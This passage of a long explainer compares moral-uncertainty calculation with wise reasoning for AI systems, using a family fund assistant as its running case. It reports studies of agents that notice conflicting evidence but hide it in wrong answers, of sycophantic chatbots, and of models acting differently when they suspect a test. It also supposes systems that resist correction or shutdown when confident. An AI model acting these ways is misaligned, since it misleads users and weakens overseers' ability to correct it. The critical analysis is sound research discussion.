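Asking Curt first has the highest total, although it is not the best option under either principle. If the assistant followed only the more probable principle, it would report him at once. That option has the lowest total because it would be a serious betrayal if confidentiality mattered more.

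MacAskill and colleagues use a similar case to argue against always following one's favourite theory. Susan has three options and is undecided whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Each of the first two is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, even though she is certain it is wrong.

If asking Curt first weren't on the list, keeping the confidence would score highest, 4 to −2. The assistant would then stay silent even though it believes that Dawn and Ralph probably have a right to know immediately. The arithmetic would still be correct, and nothing in it would show that a better option was missing.

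### What the sum takes for granted

MacAskill and colleagues start from a complete list of options. An option can be a whole plan, such as asking Curt now and reporting him tonight if he refuses, but somebody has to think of the plan before anyone can score it.

They also assume, for simplicity, that the decision-maker knows the facts, but the assistant may not know whether Dawn is about to pay the stonemason from the account. The method extends fairly easily to uncertain facts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her payment will fail before Friday, and that silence would then score −30 on the right to know instead of 0. Silence's average score on that principle falls to −9, and its total falls from 4 to −1.4.

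The hardest requirement to meet is a common scale. The table treats one point of confidentiality as worth one point of the right to know. If a point of confidentiality were worth only a tenth as much, reporting would score 5.2, asking Curt 4.4 and silence 0.4. The assistant would then report Curt, even though the credences and each principle's ranking of the options would be the same.

*Moral Uncertainty* shows how easily this can happen with a deliberately simple example, in which ordinary morality values human welfare at 10,000 and animal welfare at 1. Someone who then considers the view that all animals are equal could raise the value of animals to 10,000 or lower the value of humans to 1. Eating chicken becomes a grave moral risk if they raise the value of animals, but matters very little if they lower the value of humans.

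MacAskill and colleagues regard both versions as legitimate theories, so a person has to decide how much credence to give each. They argue that there is a principled way to put theories on one scale even where direct comparisons are meaningless. For theories that only rank options, they propose combining the rankings much as a voting system combines votes. The lack of an obvious scale therefore doesn't rule out their approach, but someone designing the assistant would have to make a controversial choice before it could add up the theories' assessments.

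### Wise strategies instead of the right values

Johnson and colleagues start from problems that don't supply a complete list of options, the facts or a common scale. Their theory has two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate actions. These strategies include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation arose and will unfold, and formal calculations. Metacognition manages them through three processes:

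- Input seeking obtains the information a strategy needs. The assistant would check whether any payment is due before Friday.
- Conflict resolution chooses between strategies that disagree, such as "tell people what happens to their money" and "keep secrets".
- Outcome monitoring checks whether the result is sensible. If Curt made the same request every month, silence would no longer be a sensible response.

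Several skills support these processes. Those that concern knowledge include intellectual humility, imagining different ways events could unfold, and noticing how cases differ. Social skills include deferring to people with more expertise, seeking other perspectives, and balancing conflicting interests.

AI alignment usually means making AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people want different things. Some want a chatbot only to be accurate, while others want it to avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Today's values may also be wrong, as many past values were, and a system built around them could slow moral progress. They therefore propose aligning AI systems with wise strategies rather than with the "right" values. They present this as an addition to alignment or perhaps a replacement for it. They also want institutions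 to channel the behaviour of AI systems, as governments and markets ideally channel people's conflicting interests.

One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, under which a system doesn't take an action that risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. In Curt's case, this rules out reporting him, which would be a serious wrong if confidentiality matters more. But it lets the assistant stay silent even if Dawn and Ralph might lose money, because silence isn't an action.

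The bias also becomes stricter as the number of norms grows. If the assistant consulted 20 norms, and each independently had a 10% chance of counting against an action, at least one would do so 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Johnson and colleagues accept that the bias needs metacognitive regulation, so that the system learns what the conflicting perspectives are and avoids overconfidence. But to act at all, the system would need some way of weighing objections to judge which are serious enough to stop it.

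One objection can also have too much influence on the expected choiceworthiness sum. If a theory with a credence of only 1% gave asking Curt first a score of −1,000, that theory alone would lower the option's total by 10 points. MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of problem fanaticism.

### Whether wise reasoning is the richer model

The case for preferring wise reasoning can be put as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

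1. The sum needs a list of options, the facts and a common scale, which hard moral problems often don't supply.
2. Wise reasoning includes ways to find these things or manage without them.
3. A system that reasons wisely will therefore make better and safer decisions than one that only calculates.

Hard problems often lack these inputs, but the formal model can at least give a reason to look for information. MacAskill and colleagues describe a philanthropist with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value. Given her current credences, the nets are worth 100,000 years of healthy human life and the campaign is worth the equivalent of 38,000, so she should buy nets.

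But there is a 1% chance that the campaign is worth 3.8 million years. Finding out for certain before choosing would gain her 3.7 million years in that case and nothing otherwise. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, and she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it. By the same method, finding out for certain which principle is right would raise the assistant's expected score from 6.6 to 10. The advice to stop and find out is therefore not unique to wise reasoning.

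The formal model is harder to apply to options that nobody has thought of. To calculate whether searching for one was worthwhile, the assistant would need to estimate what it might find. Karlan and Allen (2022) point out in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* that earlier models of decision-making required a closed environment. In an open one, people may be unsure which action their evidence supports, or even what evidence they have.

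Perspective-taking is useful here because it can suggest new options. An assistant that considered how Curt saw the situation might realise that he was ashamed and would prefer to tell the others himself. This is the best reason to think that wise reasoning adds something to a calculation based on moral uncertainty.

It is less clear that wise reasoning can work without a common scale. Johnson and colleagues describe balancing viewpoints as recognising and integrating conflicting interests, but they don't say how much weight each should get. Suppose Curt has switched off his phone and Dawn needs to know the account balance within five minutes. One wise assistant might tell her about the withdrawal, while another might say only that it can't discuss the account. Both could be humble, well informed and considerate, and it would be hard to show that either had made a mistake.

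If the two assistants had used the sum, we could at least find out whether they disagreed about the credences, the scores or the scale. The −20 for betraying a confidence is only an intuition written as a number, as a defender of wise reasoning could point out, and writing it that way shouldn't make anyone more confident in it. But Dawn could ask why it was −20 and not −5. She would have less to question if the assistant told her only that it had balanced everyone's interests. Johnson and colleagues list the best way to formalise wise reasoning as an open question.

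### Good thinking doesn't guarantee good aims

Whether wise reasoning makes a system safer depends on the system's goals. Johnson and colleagues give an example of wisdom in which Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused the defeat. This is a sensible way to plan, but it would work equally well for a candidate who meant to cancel all future elections.

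Johnson and colleagues agree that wisdom involves more than metacognition. They hope metacognition will go together with concern for others in machines because it does in people, and they cite *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, the study of public goods games. But even a strong link in people might not carry over to machines. Most people care about others to some extent, so better thinking may help them act on that concern, which a machine might not have.

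They also suggest that even a selfish agent may often do best by serving the common good, because it will meet the same partners again and others will hear how it behaved. This reason no longer applies when the agent can act unseen or no longer needs its partners. Such an agent might reason well about other people's interests and conclude that it could safely ignore those interests.

An AI system could also use perspective-taking to swindle people. If a dishonest stonemason used one to write to Dawn, it could work out that she feels guilty about the six-year delay and that a message about her parents' neglected grave would make her pay quickly. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether people could use wise AI maliciously, and whether making it wiser would reduce or increase that danger.

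Leong is more optimistic in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, and suggests that people and AI systems together could use wisdom to gain more wisdom. This would be a version of the "intelligence explosion" that some researchers expect from AI systems improving themselves. On this view, reckless developers would be less interested in wisdom technology and less able to use it. If they did acquire it, they might recognise their own foolishness. Responsible developers could use it to persuade others without manipulation.

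Leong deliberately defines wisdom broadly, which may make these predictions more plausible. They are harder to accept for wise reasoning as psychologists measure it. A reckless company might not want humility about its own plans, but it would probably pay for software that understood how its customers think.

Expected choiceworthiness doesn't guarantee good aims either. A system that gave 99% credence to a cruel theory would do cruel things even if it calculated perfectly. The formal model has a small advantage, because inspectors could see the cruel theory in its list of theories, as long as that list determined what the system did.

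A developer can avoid relying on wisdom alone by also naming the aims an AI system should have. In its constitution for its Claude models, quoted by the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". Listing "good" separately is sensible, but it brings back the question of whose idea of goodness the system should follow, a question Johnson and colleagues hoped to make less important.

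### Checking a machine's moral judgment

People are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 60 of them. MacAskill and colleagues compare moral uncertainty with doubt about the 1,000th digit of pi. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit can reasonably assign a probability of 0.1 to its being 7, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. A computer can settle that bet, but there is no comparable way to check whether confidentiality matters more than the right to know.

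"Calibrated moral uncertainty" requires an account of how much credence people should give each moral theory, a question that *Moral Uncertainty* largely sets aside. Researchers could test whether an AI system predicts what thoughtful people would conclude after a discussion, but those conclusions could be wrong.

Precise credences don't always matter. If the assistant's credence in the right to know is *p*, its three options score as follows:

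- Report now: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Keep the confidence: 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 10*p*
- Ask Curt first: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + *p*

Asking Curt first is best for any *p* between about 0.36 and 0.90, so the assistant could be badly calibrated and still choose correctly. Without that option, the best choice changes from silence to reporting at 0.75, and a small error near that point would reverse the decision. An assistant that is good at finding middle options therefore depends less on exact credences.

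Wise reasoning is no easier to check than moral uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues say that confidence is much easier to test than perspectival metacognition, and that well-developed methods for testing it work even with animals. Those tests use questions with known answers, so they can show whether the assistant is calibrated about Curt's chances of repaying the money, but not about the ethics of telling Dawn.

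Johnson and colleagues suggest measuring wisdom in AI systems by giving them detailed dilemmas and having human raters score their reflections. Karlan and Allen discuss the philosopher Jason Swartwood's objection that researchers can't measure the components of wisdom without an account of what it takes to succeed at being wise. Karlan and Allen reply that wisdom is nothing more than the components psychologists might measure. This view makes wisdom measurable, but it also means that a high score doesn't imply good judgment, as the case of the habitual appeaser shows.

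Others worry that nobody could check a wise machine's reasons. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a prize-winning essay, defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has one part that picks out promising moves almost instantly and another that searches through possible continuations. The essay compares wisdom to the first part, which can't explain the moves it picks.

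The essay therefore recommends a "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, which would work out the implications of shared moral intuitions in steps that people could check, over a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights nobody could verify. Humans would keep making the overall moral judgments, at least until they had good reason to trust the machines.

The complaint about intuition mostly doesn't apply to wise reasoning in the psychologists' sense, because coders score reasoning that people have put into words. The worry about checking remains, because AI models sometimes invent explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. A model could write a humble paragraph about Curt and Dawn after settling on its answer for some other reason. A table of credences could be just as misleading if the model filled it in afterwards.

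Leaving moral judgment to humans is also easier for an adviser than for a system that acts. Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgments. The example of the headstone assistant partly supports this view, because once Curt has told it about the money, even waiting for instructions is a moral choice to keep his secret.

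### Wisdom in the people around the machine

Karlan and Allen want everyone involved with AI systems to have practical wisdom, including the people who design, program, market and use them. They are less concerned with making the machine itself wise. They define practical wisdom as the knowledge, understanding and skill that help people find the truth about a domain and make better decisions in it. It requires broad knowledge and an awareness of one's own limits and those of the environment.

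Karlan and Allen's main example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bike. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the employee who was supposed to take over had mostly been looking at her phone. Karlan and Allen blame the design, partly because the company should have expected an employee to become bored and trusting after hours without a problem. Wiser software might have helped, but so would designers who had thought about how people behave when supervising a self-driving car.

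They also describe a loan officer who knows that an algorithm may discriminate against minorities and so takes a second look when it rejects a minority applicant. In the headstone case, a wise designer might have asked the siblings in advance how the assistant should handle private withdrawals. Curt would then have known the rule before he said anything, and the assistant would have had much less moral uncertainty to resolve.

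This approach makes the machine's judgment less important, but it doesn't guarantee good aims. Karlan and Allen take no position on how much morality the concept of practical wisdom contains, although they think people should learn about the ethical issues their decisions raise. Their example is a kidnapper who uses facial recognition to choose his next victim. He would not be using the software safely even if engineers had removed every bias from it.

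### Using both models

Each approach can accommodate the other. In Johnson and colleagues' theory, the sum is an object-level strategy, one of the formal calculations that metacognition can choose. MacAskill and colleagues look for the right rule for each situation, based on what information a decision-maker has about how theories compare. That is a kind of strategy selection, although they do it in advance and with proofs.

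Johnson and colleagues also rely on calibration. They say that well-calibrated systems could concentrate on the most likely risks. One of their ideas for building wiser AI is to make a system pause whenever its confidence falls below a calibrated threshold, then try again or seek outside verification. A system can have both wisdom and calibration, so it would be a mistake to choose between them.

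An assistant that combined the two approaches would first ask who could be affected, how each of them sees the situation, and what the assistant itself doesn't know. This might lead it to check the payment date and think of asking Curt. Next it would estimate the credences and scores, and add up the scores weighted by the credences. It would then check whether a small change in the credences or the exchange rate reversed the answer. If so, it would treat the choice as unsettled and look for another option or consult someone.

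If an assistant combined the two methods, every extra check would take time, and it would need a way to decide when to stop. Rules of thumb are useful partly because they avoid this work, and a request to move $5 between accounts shouldn't require comparing moral theories. No study shows that a system built this way would make better decisions than one using either method alone.

### Accepting human correction

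Neither model gives a system an unconditional reason to accept correction. For MacAskill and colleagues, information has value only if it might change what someone does (leaving aside benefits such as peace of mind). Suppose a human reviewer at the company that runs the assistant identifies the correct principle 90% of the time. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 in the right to know would follow the reviewer's verdict whichever principle the reviewer chose, and consulting the reviewer would raise its expected score from 6.6 to 8.2.

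Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the right to know matters more. If the reviewer disagreed, the assistant's credence should fall only to about 92%, and reporting Curt immediately would still have the highest total. Since neither verdict could change its decision, it would have no reason to ask. That would be reasonable if it really were right 99% of the time, but people most need to correct a system that is confident and mistaken.

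Intellectual humility can restore the assistant's reason to consult the reviewer. Suppose the assistant allows a 20% chance that its training has distorted its moral views, leaving them no more reliable than a coin toss. Its overall credence falls to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89, and consulting the reviewer becomes worth about 2.1 points. But a system with badly distorted views might not allow for that chance, so designers can't rely on its humility.

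Johnson and colleagues include deference to expertise among their wise strategies. In their example, a cardiologist checks whether a colleague's expertise applies before she relies on it. An AI system that treated human corrections the same way would sometimes reject them. That may be what we want when a user tells it that the Earth is flat, but it is more dangerous when the people responsible for the system are trying to stop it.

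Designers who want a system to stop even when it disagrees therefore have to make that a separate commitment. The system could still state its objection, but it would stop when an authorised person told it to. Sometimes the system would be right and the person wrong, and stopping would make the outcome worse. Accepting those worse outcomes makes sense while nobody can reliably tell a wise system from one that is only confident.

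The commitment also depends on who has authority over the system. Karlan told the University of Pittsburgh that a product could meet important safety criteria and still help a reactionary government control its people. Such a government could also be the one ordering the system to stop. Institutions have to decide who may correct a system, even one used for something as small as a family headstone fund. If any account holder can give the assistant orders, Curt can order it to stay silent about his withdrawal.

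## What is known about wise reasoning in AI systems

If Ralph described the headstone quarrel to the assistant that manages the family's fund, it would probably reply with a humble, even-handed paragraph. The reply wouldn't show that the assistant would handle the fund with the same care, or that Ralph would treat Dawn any better after reading it. Whether AI models can produce wise-sounding reasoning is a separate question from whether they act on it and from how their advice affects people in conflicts, and researchers have mostly studied the three separately.

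### Turning human tasks into benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. A benchmark for wise reasoning could score models' answers with the manual that coders use for people, but it would need new problems with the same structure as published tasks like the headstone letter. Johnson and colleagues point out that the published tasks will be in the models' training data. In a new problem, three cousins might share a boat, and one of them might order an engine before they had agreed on a price. A model that had only memorised good answers to the headstone letter should do worse on the new problem.

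The problems also have to be detailed, because wise advice depends on the circumstances. Raters have to judge the reasoning as well as the recommendation, because "pay half" could come from asking what each cousin can afford or from a habit of splitting everything evenly. Johnson and colleagues suggest that other models could do the scoring if their ratings agreed with human raters'. They would also include problems that AI systems may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

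Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes a test of whether a model changes its advice for good reasons, which a single answer can't show. Each problem unfolds over six stages. The model gives its initial advice, and then the problem changes five times. Three of the changes matter to the decision and two don't. For example, a model that has advised a laboratory on releasing research data should change its advice if an audit finds a new privacy risk, but not if the request for the data becomes more insistent.

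Raters would score seven aspects of the model's judgment. Two more scores would measure whether it responds properly to changes that matter and whether it keeps a good answer when nothing important has changed. Repeating a bad answer would earn no credit. In Piran's worked example, a model that always advises against releasing the data responds adequately to only one of the three important changes, so the test would detect a model that refuses regardless of the circumstances.

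The overall score is the lowest of the nine scores, not their average. One of Piran's hypothetical models would average 84 out of 100 but receive an overall score of 75, its score for awareness of consequences. Describing its uncertainty well couldn't make up for that weakness. The drawback is cost, which also limits research on human transcripts. Piran's planned full study would compare 24 systems on 256 problems and could require 1.24 million separate ratings.

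### The first scores

Piran has not yet run that study but reports a trial of an earlier scoring scheme. The trial tested six chatbot services, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on five medical emergencies. Physicians and AI researchers rated the advice as the evidence changed and as users applied manipulative pressure. Ratings were generally lowest for attention to long-term consequences. The trial produced only 71 completed evaluations, and nobody had defined an adequate answer in advance. Piran uses the results to show how averages hide weaknesses and does not rank the chatbots.

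*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports scores from 44 runs of a short questionnaire with nine families of models. The models averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, compared with 80.5 for justice and 76.9 for temperance. Practical wisdom scores ranged from 87.4 to 93.4 across the families, so the test barely distinguishes between the families on this trait.

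Practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense is also broader than wise reasoning. We would expect a system trained on a vast amount of writing about ethics to score high on a questionnaire, whether or not it would use that knowledge in a real decision. The results show that current models can recognise or produce answers that score as wise on a test, which is an easy standard to meet.

### Claims about what models cannot do

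Johnson and colleagues argued in early 2026 that AI systems are especially weak at perspectival metacognition. They wrote that models often produce made-up answers instead of "I don't know", and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They added that training may never be enough to fix this, because language models generate text one small piece at a time without explicit planning.

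The studies they cite for these failings date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. A more recent paper, *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), reports that models respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off. Extended reasoning lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, which would give it the best chance of noticing that a familiar-looking riddle has a twist. The result therefore applies to quick answers and doesn't establish a limit on what these models can do.

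When a model seems to lack an ability, it may sometimes have the ability but not use it unless prompted. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to bring up possible errors and biases. This resembles Glück and Baltes's experiment, in which the instruction "Try to give a wise response" helped people use knowledge they already had.

### Agents that find a conflict and don't report it

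Suppose the headstone assistant finds two invoices from the stonemason, one for $4,000 and one for $4,600. A humble assistant would notice the difference, look for an explanation and, if it found none, tell Ralph about both figures. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested for these three behaviours in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web search.

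They first asked each model research questions without letting it use any tools, and kept those on which it gave a wrong answer and stood by it. An agent built on that model then researched the same questions, so it was likely to find evidence against its own belief. In a simpler test, they gave agents a question along with conflicting evidence, such as two passages that contradicted each other. GPT-5 read the records and scored each agent on three measures:

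- *Identify*: before its final answer, the agent names a specific conflict or missing fact.
- *Solve*: after that, it makes a new attempt to settle the matter with a tool and finishes the task.
- *Escalate*: when its final answer is wrong, it tells the user about a specific disagreement or alternative answer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed the clearest gap between noticing conflicts in the evidence and telling the user about them. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, it scored 90% on *Identify*, a measure that rewards catching real conflicts and penalises false alarms. It answered 55% of the 116 questions correctly, but it didn't tell the user about a conflict in any of its 52 or so wrong answers. When agents were given contradictory evidence at the outset, one running GPT-5 mentioned the disagreement in 3.3% of its wrong answers, while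 one running a much smaller model, Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, did so in 68%.

Across all the agents and tasks, higher accuracy was associated with being less likely to admit uncertainty in wrong answers. The conflicting information tended to appear early, most often in the first tenth of an agent's steps, so the agents usually had time to follow it up.

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions telling them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion and to report any remaining uncertainty, but still to give an answer. The table shows the results for four of the five agents on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require information from many documents.

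| Model running the agent | Wrong answers that reported a conflict: before | After | Accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

Three of the four reported conflicts much more often, so they evidently could have done so all along. The gain didn't carry over to every task, since Claude Code's rate on BrowseComp rose only from 0 to 3.9%. Accuracy fell in every row. Sun and colleagues did not test whether these falls could be due to chance, but Nemotron's 19-point drop on 405 questions is far too large to be.

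It is less certain that the instruction taught the agents to doubt only when warranted, as a wise assistant should. *Escalate* counts only wrong answers, so an agent that started reporting doubts about every answer, including the correct ones, would improve its score as much as one that had learned when to doubt.

The low rates before the instruction may understate how candid some agents were. *Escalate* required the agent to name what was in conflict, so "I don't know" and "please verify this" earned no credit. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's judgments on this measure 72% of the time. A few results depend on almost no data, such as Claude Code's rate of 50% on another set of questions, which is based on two wrong answers.

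The experiment is still the best evidence here on whether AI systems act on their humility, because it examined what the agents did rather than how they described themselves. But it dealt with facts and covered only one component of wise reasoning. Sun and colleagues note that they did not test whether agents resist a user's pressure to agree, which would matter more in a family quarrel.

### Why a humble answer is weak evidence

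Developers usually train a model by rewarding its outputs, not the reasoning that led to them. Johnson and colleagues warn that an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons, so a model may learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without the metacognition behind them. If raters like the phrase "I may be wrong", a model can learn to include it even when there is no reason for doubt.

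Training can also teach a model to guess rather than admit ignorance. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Sun and colleagues think this kind of scoring may explain why accurate agents so rarely report uncertainty. How humble a model sounds therefore depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

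Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when the combination is right. A stock phrase would be less likely to earn that reward. But the model also generates the stated strategy, which may not be the one that produced the answer.

Another problem is that models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they suspect a test. They may still behave as they normally would. But if they don't, the test shows how they act when they suspect they are being checked, which may differ from how they act when Curt asks them to keep quiet about $800.

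Researchers can't easily correct for this. If a model voiced suspicion in 190 of 200 cases, the other ten would be too few for a useful comparison, and they might differ from the rest in other ways. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, which is why Mischkowski and colleagues told their students that the anagram experiment was about music. A cover story like this may not work on a model that can recognise a typical test.

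Moral dilemmas written for a benchmark are especially easy to game, because it is fairly obvious which kind of answer will look wise. Sun and colleagues' research questions are harder to game because, although an agent might recognise them as benchmark questions, nothing in them indicates that the user wants to hear about conflicting sources.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

People already bring their conflicts to chatbots, and the best-studied risk is sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery from an AI system. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models, partly with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models affirmed what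 the poster had done in 51% of cases on average.

Reddit voters can be wrong about who is at fault, and some of the posters may have deserved more sympathy than they got. The models tested included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are now old, so 51% is a poor estimate for the newest systems. The models' age matters less for the experiments on how flattery affects people.

In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot over eight rounds. All participants then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the effect of flattery on these seven-point ratings, with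 the percentage change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (−21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

As with self-distancing, the effects were smaller for real conflicts but still clear (95% CI 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for repair). Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference, so labeling the chatbot as an AI would probably not protect Ralph.

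Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is worrying for anyone who hopes a chatbot will supply an outsider's viewpoint. Ralph may ask a chatbot because it has no stake in the headstone, and then give its agreement more weight for that reason. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues also found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

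The experiments compared flattering advice with less flattering advice and had no control group that received no advice, so they can't show how much of the difference arose because flattery made people surer of themselves and how much because the less flattering advice made them less sure. Participants also reported only what they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

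Feeling more in the right isn't always a mistake. If Nina asked a chatbot whether she was selfish to see her friends, it should tell her that she wasn't. But a sycophantic chatbot would reassure Paul as well because, like a habitual appeaser, it sides with whoever is asking, regardless of the merits of the case.

People seem to like flattery from chatbots. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. People may notice the flattery and still like it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32), though everyday flattery is presumably harder to spot.

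*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed the effects for longer, over three weeks. By the end of that study, participants were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. When they could choose, most preferred it to a more balanced AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. As the title indicates, dealing with other people came to seem harder and less rewarding. If so, Ralph could become less patient about talking to Dawn, as well as more certain about who was right.

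Conversation with an AI need not have this effect. In Mahjabin and Baten's study, talking with a chatbot designed to ask questions about humility raised people's ratings of their own humility. But a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has a reason to keep the flattery.

### AI as a mediator

An AI mediator has to satisfy more than one person, which changes how useful flattery is. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system presents the draft with the best combined ranking,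 the members criticise it, and the first model revises it.

In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. The successful statements followed the majority position but also included the minority's objections.

Suppose Ralph, Curt and Dawn used such a system. Ralph writes that he never agreed to the bill, Curt writes that he can't afford it, and Dawn writes that she has waited six years. A statement that praised Ralph's restraint would lose Dawn's support. All three might support a statement that their parents should have a stone by spring and that nobody should order anything until all three agree on a price. The system would have to consider Dawn's view because her ranking counts, whereas a chatbot that talks only to Ralph has only his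 approval to win.

The studies compared here tested different kinds of system on different kinds of conflict. Tessler and colleagues studied disagreements over public questions among people with no shared history, while Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes. Nobody scored the participants in the mediation experiments for wise reasoning, so they may have converged because they understood one another better or because a well-written statement was easy to accept.

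A statement that everyone endorses can still be vague or unfair. The system searches for agreement and doesn't separately test whether a claim is true or a settlement is just. It can only weigh the opinions it receives, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. If the town that barred one ethnic group from voting included only residents who could already vote, the process might produce a statement on council elections that every participant was happy to sign.
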